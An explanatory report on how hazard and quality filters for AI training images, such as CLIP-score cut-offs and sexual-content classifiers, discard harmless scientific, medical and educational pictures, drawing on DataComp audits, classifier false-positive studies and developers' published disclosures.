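# How filters for hazardous images remove legitimate scientific, medical and educational pictures from AI training data

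## What is a visual hazard filter, and why would it remove harmless pictures?

A visual hazard filter is an automatic rule or classifier that removes unsafe pictures from an AI model's training data. Models that read or generate images learn from billions of pictures from the web, each paired with the text attached to it. That is too many for people to review, so developers use software to sort them. Most of this filtering targets pornography and gore. Some developers also filter for material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though it is unclear how much they do this with pictures.

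Pictures of weapons work show many of the same things as pictures of ordinary science, such as benches, flasks, protective clothing, pressure vessels and machines cut open to show their parts. A coarse filter, which reacts to the broad subject or setting, will remove legitimate pictures along with dangerous ones (collateral removal). No public experiment has measured this loss directly for weapons filters by training a model on images that passed a laboratory or weapons filter and then testing its knowledge of science. The evidence comes from related cases, mainly audits of image filters for quality, sexual content and violence, and experiments with text filters.

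### One photograph on its way to a training set

A school chemistry page might include a photograph of a round flask, a condenser and a clamp stand on a bench. The photograph's likely path is easiest to follow in DataComp, an academic benchmark for building image-text datasets, because its builders documented each step. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) describe that path in *Who's in and who's out?* before auditing what one of DataComp's filters kept.

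Dataset builders start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They search the code of each page for images with alt text, a short description that a screen reader reads aloud or a browser shows when the picture fails to load. They leave out pictures without alt text before any filter runs. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had something useless, such as "blank". Website owners also write a lot of alt text for search engines, with little regard for what the picture shows.

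Suppose the chemistry teacher wrote "simple distillation apparatus". The builders download the photograph from its address, if the link still works. They remove entries that repeat the same address and text, and try to remove pictures that also appear in the tests they will later give the model. LAION, a research group whose open datasets have trained well-known image generators, also discards very short texts and extremely small or large images.

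The hazard filter comes next. DataComp ran several classifiers over pictures and texts to catch "not safe for work" (NSFW) material, which is mostly sexual content. A filter for weapons-relevant pictures could run at the same point. The remaining 12.8 billion picture-text pairs make up a pool called CommonPool. A quality filter then discards most of that pool, and the rest is used for training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it connects pictures like this one with words like "distillation".

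The order of the filtering steps limits what outsiders can learn. Hong and colleagues start their audit from CommonPool, which NSFW classifiers had already filtered, and they warn that those classifiers may also have excluded some groups unevenly. If a hazard filter had already removed the picture of the flask, an audit of the later step would not detect the loss.

### How CLIP compares a picture with its text

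The usual quality filter relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and English texts. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part turns a text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained both parts so that a picture and its own text would produce embeddings pointing in similar directions, while a picture and the text from a different pair would not.

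The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. With **u** for the picture and **v** for the text, it is (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|), which can run from −1 to 1. The cut-offs used in practice look low. Pairs had to score above 0.3 to enter LAION-400M, and the cut-off for LAION's later English set was 0.28. DataComp's builders kept the top 30% of CommonPool, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with a smaller version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. The same cut-off can therefore keep a different share of pairs depending on the version.

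This calculation doesn't measure danger. If the teacher had written "Figure 3" under the flask, the pair would probably have scored badly and been removed, even though nobody objected to the flask. This step removes a large share of pairs. LAION-5B started with about 50 billion and ended with about 5 billion. When scientific images are missing from a finished dataset, the cause could therefore be a hazard filter or a poor caption.

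### From a score to a decision

A hazard classifier often begins with the same embedding. For example, NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data, feeds the 768 numbers in a picture's CLIP embedding to a small neural network (about 20 megabytes), which returns a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). Developers train such classifiers on examples labeled safe or unsafe, adjusting the network until its output fits the labels. The score therefore reflects how closely a new picture's embedding resembles those of the unsafe examples. A classifier that uses only the embedding cannot separate two pictures whose embeddings are nearly the same.

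A filter decides whether to discard a picture by comparing its score with a threshold. By default, the NVIDIA tool discards any picture that scores above 0.5. NVIDIA advises users to look at a sample of scores and choose a threshold that suits their own purposes, which is sensible because 0.5 is arbitrary. A weapons classifier whose unsafe examples happened to contain a lot of glassware might give the teacher's photograph a score of 0.35. The filter would then keep the photograph at a threshold of 0.5 but discard it at 0.3, and a developer worried about missing something dangerous will be tempted to choose 0.3.

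Text filters can work in two steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a keyword list to pick out documents, which a classifier then scored.

To see what the basic measures capture, suppose a filter runs over 1,000 pictures, of which 20 are truly hazardous and 40 are harmless scientific images.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless, scientific | 20 | 20 | 40 |
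| Harmless, other | 29 | 911 | 940 |
| All pictures | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous pictures that the filter removes, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed pictures that are hazardous, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that the filter removes, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

Nearly three in four of the pictures this filter removed were harmless. It removed half of the harmless scientific pictures, a false positive rate of 50%, compared with about 3% for everything else. The overall false positive rate is still only 5% because science is a small part of the collection, so a developer could report that figure with the filter's 90% recall and sound careful. A lower threshold would probably catch one or both of the missed hazards, but it would also remove more harmless pictures.

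### Three ways to lose a harmless picture

These measures assume that someone knows which pictures are truly hazardous. A useful check is to show several careful people the removed picture and the developer's written policy, and ask them what the policy requires.

If the policy requires removing a harmless picture, the policy is too broad, and the classifier has applied it correctly. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because developers usually score a classifier against labels that follow the policy. Under a rule to remove all laboratory scenes, a classifier could reach perfect precision while discarding every picture of a school flask on the web.

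If reviewers agree that the policy allows the picture, the classifier has made an error. It may have learned to react to gloves or glassware because these were common in its unsafe examples.

Careful reviewers sometimes disagree about a picture because it is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and they weigh those uses differently. More classifier training cannot settle such cases, because the training labels would contain the same disagreement.

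A filter can remove a harmless picture even when its classifier makes no mistake, because the policy itself may cover that picture. A textbook apparatus diagram, for example, usually shows a general technique that any chemistry student learns. A policy aimed at weapons production would allow the diagram, but a rule against laboratory equipment would exclude it.

A surgical photograph has no obvious connection to CBRN weapons, so dual-use concerns hardly apply. A violence filter may still remove it because blood and open tissue resemble injury. The removal is an error if the policy exempts medical images, but the policy itself is at fault if it bans graphic wounds in general.

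When a filter removes a picture of a weapon in a museum, the problem is mostly one of policy, because the classifier can be right that the picture shows a weapon and a rule against weapons covers it. The setting, the label on the case and perhaps the alt text ("field gun, city museum") show that the display is harmless. A filter that uses only the picture's embedding has no access to the alt text, and a rule that bans objects regardless of setting would exclude the picture even if it did.

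The engineering cutaway is the hardest of the four to judge. Any sensible policy should allow a drawing of an ordinary water pump with its casing removed. But a cutaway shows how something works, and when equipment has both civil and military uses, reviewers may disagree about whether to show students that information or withhold it. The amount of detail and what else is easily available both matter. This disagreement may be the true reason for the loss of such a picture, even if the developer records it as a correct removal.

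So the reason belongs to the picture and the policy together. An outsider who knows only that a cutaway disappeared cannot say why.

### What developers have disclosed

No large developer appears to have published its policy for filtering training images for CBRN content. Google publishes ShieldGemma 2, an image safety classifier that anyone can test, and the *ShieldGemma model card* lists its harm types as dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content. However, this does not show which filters Google applied to its own training images.

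OpenAI has come closest to describing a CBRN filter that might cover images. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists CBRN among the subjects that safety classifiers filter out of training data, along with hateful content, violence and child sexual abuse material. GPT-4o learned from text, pictures and sound together, so the same screening may have covered pictures, but OpenAI does not say that it did. The card's only line about image datasets concerns image generation and names only explicit content. OpenAI later reused the CBRN filters for an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). That model handles only text. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI filters text for CBRN content, but it is only possible that it filters images the same way. OpenAI also concedes in the GPT-4o card that filtering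 alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", which fits the museum display and the cutaway.

OpenAI's newer documents are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering in its passage on training data, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than a billion training images, including diagrams, and filtering for quality and safety. It says that measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files).

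OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a biological-risk policy for images, which applies to the pictures users upload and those the model produces. OpenAI calls the recall and precision of this check "comparable" to those of its text systems but gives no figures. Blocking at that stage may leave a user without an answer, but it removes nothing from the training data. For training, the company mentions safety classifiers for "harmful or sensitive content", and its only example is explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor.

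Google names its categories more plainly, and they do not include CBRN. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, says that processing "may" involve filtering pornographic, violent or child-abuse content. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has nearly the same list, applied "on a case-by-case basis". The *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for Google's image generator, lists the removal of "unsafe, violent, or low-quality images" as one item, so readers cannot tell which losses come from a hazard filter and which from a quality filter.

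In a 2025 experiment with text, Anthropic used a classifier to remove CBRN weapons information from pretraining data. It has published much less about filtering pictures. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports more than a billion training images and summarizes the removal of illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Muse Spark, mentions "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" without naming a hazard category. Meta uses the same sentence in its summary for Muse Image, an image generator.

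No company states in these documents how many pictures a hazard filter removed, what they showed, where the threshold was set or how often the filter was wrong. Companies also disclose little about text filters. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit research group behind the text-filter experiment, says that some developers report safety filtering but none describe their methods. A researcher told Fortune that companies withhold details because of competition and concerns about copyright.

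The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, has found 80 summaries and grades them in *GPAI Training Transparency*. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro's gets a C+ and a C, and those for Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each get a C and a D+. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab objects to wording that relies on "may", because it leaves readers unsure whether a company took a given step.

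Better answers to the same questions might not help much with the removal of harmless pictures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries include details about the removal of illegal content, and further information is voluntary. A photograph of a flask on a school bench is legal throughout the Union, so a company that discarded every such photograph would have nothing to report under that heading.

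## What did CLIP filtering keep and discard in DataComp?

Companies disclose so little about their filters that the most detailed evidence comes from an open dataset. DataComp is a contest in building training sets. Entrants train the same model with the same code and the same amount of computing, and may change only the data. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced the contest and CommonPool, the 12.8 billion image-text pairs from which entrants choose. Anyone can download the list of web addresses and texts, run a filter on it and see what the filter removes. Hong and colleagues did this with CLIP filtering, which is a quality filter, so their results are only indirect evidence about filters for hazardous images.

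### How the builders settled on 30%

CommonPool had already lost a lot of material before CLIP filtering began. Gadre and colleagues found about 88 billion candidate pairs in Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022 and tried to download about 40 billion of them, but only 16.8 billion downloads succeeded. Classifiers for unsafe text and images then removed about 19% of those, or some 3.2 billion pairs. At the chosen threshold, the image classifier was stricter than Google's commercial detector, flagging 14.4% of a sample of 40,000 images compared with 3.5%. The researchers also noticed that their text classifier handled acronyms poorly, which suggests it may also misjudge scientific captions, though they did not measure this effect.

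The DataComp researchers chose a quality filter by training models on differently filtered versions of the pool and comparing their test results. Keeping roughly the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores worked better than keeping many more or many fewer. On the full pool, this raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, from 72.3% with no filter to 76.4%. The average over all 38 tests rose from 62.1% to 65.0%. These gains explain the method's appeal. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still treats filtering as a normal step in building datasets of this kind.

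A second filter for the finished dataset, DataComp-1B, sorted pictures into 100,000 groups by visual similarity and kept only the groups closest to ImageNet's training photographs. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 79.2% and left 1.4 billion pairs, about 11% of the pool. ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 categories includes beakers and Petri dishes, so the filter may have kept some laboratory glassware, but the list has no category for gels, spectra or circuit diagrams.

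DataComp picked the winning filter by how well models did on 38 tests, only two of which were medical. In both, PatchCamelyon and Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a microscope image of tissue shows cancer that has spread. Models did about as well as random guessing on both, whichever filter the builders had used. Some other tests are loosely scientific, such as recognizing satellite images, flower species and animals photographed by camera traps. None of the 38 covers chemistry, laboratory equipment or figures from research papers, apart from ImageNet's few categories of laboratory glassware.

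A filter that discarded every tissue slide in CommonPool would therefore probably have scored no worse. The builders found that their conclusions changed little when they excluded the five tests on which models scored close to chance. But that check could not reveal a loss of scientific ability that the other 33 tests did not measure either. The builders also warn that ImageNet accuracy, which tracked the overall average almost perfectly, was a much less reliable guide to individual tests and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

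### Languages, faces and regions

Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool. They filtered it with ViT-L/14, the larger version of CLIP, using its cut-off of 0.243, and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million pairs. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group that the filter kept.

In a subsample of 100,000 texts, a language detector classed 35.5% as English. Of these, 48% passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of all samples. English therefore made up about 57% of the filtered dataset (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30), which implies that all other languages together passed at only about 20%. One would expect this from a model that OpenAI trained on English texts. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates, and rarer languages generally had lower ones.

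Hong and colleagues call this pattern, in which groups that are already rare in the raw data also lose a larger share of their pairs, exclusion amplification. They introduce the term with results from Amazon's face-analysis software, Rekognition, which detected exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 pictures. It labeled 42.1% more of these pictures male than female before CLIP filtering, and 63.9% more after.

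Those percentages describe how many more male than female pictures there were, and they imply pass rates of about 25% for female pictures and 29% for male ones. Suppose the raw data hold 100 female pictures and 142 male ones. The filter keeps about 25 and 41, so a difference of less than four percentage points in pass rates widens the male surplus from 42% to 64%. The change is smaller when measured as a share of the single-face pictures, where the female part fell from about 41% to 38%.

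A second method, which compared each face with a database of portraits whose subjects had stated their own gender and race, gave similar pass rates of 25% and 28%. The more common gender also passed more often in both age groups, female among people who looked younger than 20 and male among those who looked older.

Pass rates by race did not track how common each group was. The second method labeled about two thirds of the faces White, yet those pictures had a lower pass rate than pictures labeled Latino or Black. Only pictures labeled Asian had a lower rate. Rarity in the raw data evidently does not always lead to a low pass rate, so we can't assume from rarity alone that scientific pictures pass less often.

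Pairs from websites with Western country domains generally passed the filter at higher rates than pairs from other countries' domains. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in server locations, which they could identify for about 770,000 pairs. When they looked only at English texts, the gap narrowed and some non-Western countries had high pass rates, so language explains part of the regional difference.

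Texts with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" also passed the filter at much lower rates than texts with other identity words. Earlier researchers had found the same tendency in blocklists meant to remove offensive text, a purpose CLIP does not have.

### Stock photos, worksheets and unsafe websites

Hong and colleagues ranked the websites with at least 10,000 pairs in their sample by pass rate, and the highest were mostly online shops and stock photo agencies. The top 20 included Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell worksheets and other teaching materials to one another, so the filter does not always discard educational pictures. Worksheets may pass more often because sellers want buyers to find them through search engines and therefore describe them fully and in plain words. A university department has no such incentive to describe the old lecture slides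 on its website.

Hong and colleagues also sorted about 94,000 websites by topic, using labels from the internet company Cloudflare. Stock photo sites passed at a rate 20 percentage points above the next category. Education was among the five most common categories in the raw data. The labels also cover science, but the researchers draw no conclusion about it. A pass rate for science websites would be hard to interpret because each label applies to a whole site, including its logos, staff portraits and advertisements. In news, for example, popular sites passed at above-average rates, while the broad category was below average.

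Hong and colleagues also checked job titles, which are a little closer to specialist subjects. Texts that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious occupations passed the filter slightly less often. The effect is so small that the researchers are reluctant to draw conclusions from it, and they are probably right.

The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of the 4,104 pairs from websites with unsafe labels, or 25%, which is close to the average of 30%. Hong and colleagues found sexually explicit wording in 211 of the pairs, and the filter kept only 11 of those, or about 5%. They suggest that dataset builders could drop the unsafe websites altogether, as a simple but incomplete remedy.

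That would be a coarse filter, because it would remove a picture based on its website, whatever the picture showed. Their unsafe group combines Cloudflare's labels for pornography, violence, extremism and weapons. They flagged no sexually explicit wording in about 95% of the texts but did not look at the pictures, and nobody knows how many of the pictures were harmless.

### Limits of the audit

CommonPool doesn't record who appears in a picture, so Hong and colleagues had to infer the groups from software or keywords. The choice of method can determine whether the filter appears to favor women. Pictures in which Rekognition found a single female face passed at about 25%, below average, while pictures whose text contained "woman" or "women" passed at 61%, twice the average. Both results can be true, since a text with one of those words is probably in English and probably describes something.

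The results are also correlations. Pictures of one group may pass more often because they come from websites that write careful alt text, even if CLIP treats them no differently. The discarded pictures are missing from the dataset either way, but anyone who wants to recover them needs to know the cause, because better captions would fix poor alt text and a better model would fix unequal treatment by CLIP.

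The audit also leaves out the second filter, which favored pictures resembling ImageNet, and it includes no pass rates for chemistry, medicine or any other scientific field.

### Why a scientific figure might score badly

A simple, direct test would compare the CLIP scores of scientific figures and ordinary photographs from the same pool, but Hong and colleagues did not run one. The argument that figures score badly relies on indirect evidence, some of which suggests that they don't.

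Terse captions such as "Figure 3" are the most plausible cause. Gadre and colleagues give an example from the unfiltered pool in which a picture of a bicycle is paired with only the text "IMG_2187.jpg". Medical publishing has a milder version of the problem. *OpenMedReason* (2026), which built training data from medical figures, used a text filter that often rejected captions for only naming a condition or treatment. Those rejections show that such captions are common, but they don't show how CLIP would rate them, because the filter did not use CLIP scores.

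Specialist words in a caption may also make a pair less likely to pass the filter. To build CLIP's training set, OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. A word like "dog" would have reached that limit easily, while the name of a staining technique might have matched few pairs or none. CLIP would then have had little chance to learn which pictures the name belongs with. This is an inference from how OpenAI collected the data, and it needs testing.

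Journal captions can also be too long for CLIP, which reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). A caption that explains six panels can easily exceed that. *Graph-Based Captioning* (2024) avoided the limit by splitting long captions into sentences, scoring each one and averaging the scores. A simpler filter would cut the caption off, perhaps before the description of the panel that takes up most of the picture.

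*CLIP-CID* (2024) notes that pictures with visible text often get high CLIP scores, and treats this as a weakness of the method. CLIP can read to some extent, so a picture of the word "photosynthesis" matches the caption "photosynthesis". This could help explain why the worksheets did well, if their titles are in large letters.

A research figure probably benefits less, because its labels are small and CLIP usually processes a copy shrunk to 224 pixels on each side. Alt text also rarely repeats labels such as "a", "b" or "20 µm".

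Some developers remove scientific figures on purpose. *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (2024) started from millions of figures in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, most of which were charts and graphs. To collect medical images, the project removed the charts with a CLIP-based classifier that was 91% accurate in validation. It also dropped captions with fewer than five medical terms, so specialist wording helped keep a picture in the dataset. To focus on human clinical cases, *OpenMedReason* likewise rejected many schematics, plots, instruments and bench experiments. These choices make sense for a clinical model but would be poor ones for a model meant to help in a chemistry laboratory. Developers would call the filter a quality filter in either case.

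### Later studies of filters and rare subjects

Newer filters do not necessarily take more account of specialist pictures. *HyperCLIP* (2024) filtered DataComp with a "data filtering network", a CLIP model trained specially to select data. Its makers trained it on 357 million pairs that people had checked, then tuned it on ImageNet and other datasets, including two collections of captioned photographs. *HyperCLIP* also required each text to be in English and to contain a word from ImageNet's longer list of categories. Neither step targets science, but a caption consisting only of technical terms could easily fail the word test.

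The best experiment on how quality filters affect less common subjects is in Google DeepMind's *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each. The first was a random sample of English pairs, a CLIP filter selected the second from English pairs, and a different matching classifier selected the third. They trained the same kind of model on each set and compared error rates after training each one on 30 billion examples, counting repeats.

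| Test (error rate, lower is better) | Random English sample | CLIP filter | Other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Western-centered tests, average | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Cultural diversity tests, average | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Naming the country a photograph comes from | 68.9% | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Recognizing types of colorectal tissue | 25.3% | 27.1% | 26.5% |

The CLIP filter raised scores on the standard tests by about one percentage point and lowered scores on the cultural tests by more than five. Both English datasets had 5 billion pairs, so neither size nor language can explain these changes. A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have adopted the filter without noticing the drop on the cultural tests.

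This is stronger evidence than Hong and colleagues had, because it measures how filtering affects what a model can do, but it is weaker evidence about science. In the comparison's only medical test, on colorectal tissue, the CLIP-filtered model did better at the first four checkpoints (20.8% error against 24.8% after 10 billion examples) and worse at the last one. These results are too erratic to support any conclusion about medical images.

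Wang and colleagues also compared unfiltered datasets of different sizes. Moving from 10 billion to 100 billion different image-text pairs did not significantly change scores on standard tests but clearly improved them on cultural ones. One model became better at identifying where photographs of household life came from, with accuracy rising from 35.9% to 41.7% for the same amount of computing. The researchers attribute such gains partly to rare subjects, which appear in useful numbers only in very large collections. If the same is true of specialist scientific subjects, a filter that removes rare pictures could do real damage.

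Scientific material may not behave the same way. When Wang and colleagues built their models into a system that answers questions about pictures, the amount of earlier training data hardly affected its science scores. With 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, it scored 69.8, 70.0 and 70.6 on a test about science diagrams, and 95.4, 94.9 and 94.4 on a set of school science questions. These systems had extra training for each test, which could hide a difference, and school science is not very specialized. The smaller datasets were also random samples, so they held the same mix of subjects as the largest one. Wang and colleagues did not run these science tests on models trained on the filtered datasets, which would be the most useful comparison.

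### The same arithmetic for a hazard filter

DataComp's builders applied one CLIP cut-off to billions of image-text pairs and chose it for its average test results. This unintentionally made the dataset more English and more male. A hazard filter typically uses a single threshold too, so its developers could also shift a dataset's contents without intending to.

The formula for the share of English texts also applies to scientific pictures. In the previous section's invented example of 1,000 pictures, harmless scientific pictures made up 4% of the collection. The hazard filter kept half of them and about 93% of all pictures, so their share falls to 0.04 × 0.50 / 0.93, or about 2.1%. Suppose a CLIP filter then keeps the remaining scientific pictures at half its average rate. Their share drops to about 1%, a quarter of the original 4%. A team that tested only one of the two filters would have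 seen only part of this loss.

A quality filter can change a dataset more than a hazard filter can, since DataComp's discarded 70% of the pool and a hazard filter might discard 1%. But 1% of CommonPool is 128 million pairs, enough to include most of the pictures of a rarely pictured subject. A hazard classifier is also more likely to remove a large share of one subject's pictures, because it judges what a picture shows. CLIP scores are supposed to measure only how well a picture matches its text, but they still favored some kinds of content over others.

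## Which harmless pictures do image safety classifiers get wrong?

The clearest measurements are of classifiers that detect sexual content. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three of them on more than 34,000 harmless pictures and counted the mistakes. This is more direct evidence about hazard filters than the studies of CLIP filtering, but it covers sexual content rather than weapons, and nearly all the pictures show everyday life.

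### An audit of three sexual-content classifiers

NSFW-CNN is an image-recognition network that flags a picture when its score for pornography exceeds 0.7. CLIP-classifier feeds a picture's CLIP embedding to a small network, trained on about 242,000 pictures, and uses the same threshold. LAION released it alongside LAION-5B so that users could filter the data themselves. CLIP-distance compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts and flags the picture if it closely matches one. It serves as the safety checker in a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

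Leu and colleagues tested image safety classifiers on 11,106 web pictures from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and 11,628 photographs from MSCOCO, a common test set of everyday scenes. Annotators in earlier projects had recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in both sets, and their apparent age in GCC. As a control, the researchers added 11,685 pictures without people from the PASS dataset. They treated every picture as safe, so each flag counted as a false positive.

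| False positive rate | No people (PASS) | Everyday scenes (MSCOCO) | Web pictures (GCC) | GCC, women only | GCC, men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.009% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

CLIP-classifier flagged only one picture without people (0.009%) but 834 of the GCC pictures (7.509%). In GCC, the rates at which it flagged pictures of women and men differed by almost 17.9 percentage points. Most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sports, eating or posing for a camera.

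The average of 7.5% is less than half the rate for women and more than ten times the rate for men, who appear in more of the pictures. On MSCOCO the average is only 2.1%, but the rate for women is 5.1%. A developer who compared the three classifiers only on pictures without people would have chosen CLIP-classifier, and then lost nearly one in five pictures of women from a set like GCC.

Removing CLIP-classifier's false positives would also raise the ratio of pictures of men to pictures of women in the GCC sample from about 1.75 to about 2.14. This is another example of exclusion amplification, here caused by a hazard filter.

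In GCC, the same classifier flagged 12.3% of pictures of people who looked 15 to 29. It also flagged 8.4% of pictures of people with lighter skin, compared with 1.9% for people with darker skin. Leu and colleagues treat the skin-tone result with caution because the lighter-skinned group was about eight times larger. CLIP-distance did worst on pictures of children, flagging 9.1% of them. Many of the flagged pictures showed babies in diapers or without clothes.

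The audit has no figures for recall because the researchers lacked a reliable set of unsafe pictures and had ethical concerns about collecting one. NSFW-CNN's low false positive rates could therefore mean that it is accurate or that it rarely flags anything.

### Faces, hands and food

Leu and colleagues also made heatmaps showing which parts of a picture raised its score. For the two classifiers built on CLIP, they hid random patches of each picture and recorded how the score changed. CLIP-classifier responded mainly to faces, especially women's. In one picture the heatmap centered on a woman's face even though a man with much more bare skin stood beside her.

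NSFW-CNN responded to hands, women's faces and people eating. CLIP-distance responded to the food itself, including sausages, bananas and the holes in donuts, probably because their shapes resemble something on its list of concepts. Neither of the other two classifiers flagged any picture that showed only food.

A heatmap shows which parts of a picture a classifier responded to, but not why. Leu and colleagues could not tell whether pictures of people eating scored higher because of open mouths or because such pictures are often close-ups of faces.

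*Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse materials (CSAM)* (2024) gives stronger evidence about the cause because it tested a change to the training data. The first version of its classifier was trained on few neutral pictures and, much like NSFW-CNN, wrongly flagged people eating and close-ups of hands. These false positives disappeared after the developers added a training stage with larger datasets.

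A shortage of neutral examples can cause such mistakes. In an invented example, a developer trains a weapons classifier on equal numbers of unsafe and safe pictures, and glassware appears in 90% of the unsafe ones but 2% of the safe ones. Based on glassware alone, a picture that contains it has about a 98% chance of being unsafe (90 out of 92). Now suppose the developer adds school and hospital laboratories to the safe set, keeping the two sets equal in size, until 60% of the safe pictures contain glassware. The chance falls to 60% (90 out of 150), and the classifier has to rely on other features to separate the two groups.

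In this example, glassware does appear in the unsafe pictures, so the classifier has learned a real pattern in its training set. This causes mistakes only on harmless pictures of a kind missing from that set.

### What DALL·E 2's filters removed

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) is a rare account of how a hazard filter affected a developer's own training data. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, an image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures that it had filtered for graphic violence and sexual content.

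For each category, the company wrote a definition, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples, and then chose more pictures for people to label. To reduce false positives, it set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly everything unsafe, along with many harmless pictures, and had people label the flagged pictures. To find unsafe pictures the classifier missed, it trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labeled data, noted which unsafe examples they tended to misclassify, and searched the full dataset for similar pictures.

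Even after this work, the filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not violate OpenAI's content policy. If the dataset had at least 200 million pictures, the filters removed at least 10 million, and probably more than five million of those were harmless.

OpenAI knowingly accepted this loss when it set the final thresholds to favor recall over precision, reasoning that it could teach a model new things later but could not easily remove what it had learned. That argument is sensible for gore but less convincing for specialist subjects, because someone has to notice what a model is missing before teaching it.

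*DiffusionDB* (2022), which introduces a collection of AI-generated pictures and their prompts, reports a similar trade-off in a sexual-content detector tested on 5,000 hand-labeled pictures. The detector caught 97% of the sexual pictures (its recall), but only 32% of the pictures it flagged were sexual (its precision), so about two in three flagged pictures were harmless. The pictures came from a server that banned explicit content, so few were sexual, which probably explains part of the low precision.

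The filters also removed pictures from DALL·E 2's training data unevenly. They looked only at the pictures, so OpenAI could use the captions as a separate check. After filtering, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" 6% less often. OpenAI had also trained two versions of an earlier generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

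OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualized settings more often, in which case even a filter that made no mistakes would have removed more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers OpenAI's next version of the generator, mentions both possibilities. The caption counts alone can't distinguish between them. Leu and colleagues tested only harmless pictures, so their results support the second cause, at least for the classifiers they studied.

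### How reweighting restored the balance

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so cats make up two thirds of what is left. Training works by reducing a measure of error called the loss. Doubling the loss for every dog picture has the same effect as showing each one twice, which restores the even split.

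Nobody had sorted the real dataset into groups like these, so OpenAI calculated a weight for each picture automatically:

1. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. It trained a simple classifier, on top of a small CLIP model, to estimate the probability *p* that a given picture came from the unfiltered dataset.
3. It gave each picture in the filtered dataset a weight of *p* / (1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.
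4. It trained the image generator further, multiplying each picture's loss by its weight.

Because step 1 draws equally from both datasets, the weight estimates how common a kind of picture was before filtering, divided by how common it is afterward. Dogs fell from a half to a third of the pictures, so their weight is 1/2 ÷ 1/3, or 1.5. Cats rose from a half to two thirds, so theirs is 0.75. Each dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each cat picture, as in the simpler version.

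OpenAI kept the classifier in step 2 weak so that it would learn broad categories rather than the filter's exact rule. A classifier that learned the rule perfectly would give the same weight to every picture that had passed the filter, which would leave the balance unchanged.

When OpenAI counted each caption by the weight of its picture, "man" and "woman" returned to within 1% of their original frequency. Most of the other words it checked also moved closer to their original frequency, but the company gives no figures for them. Anyone with access to the captions could run the same count on "surgery", "anatomy" or "microscope".

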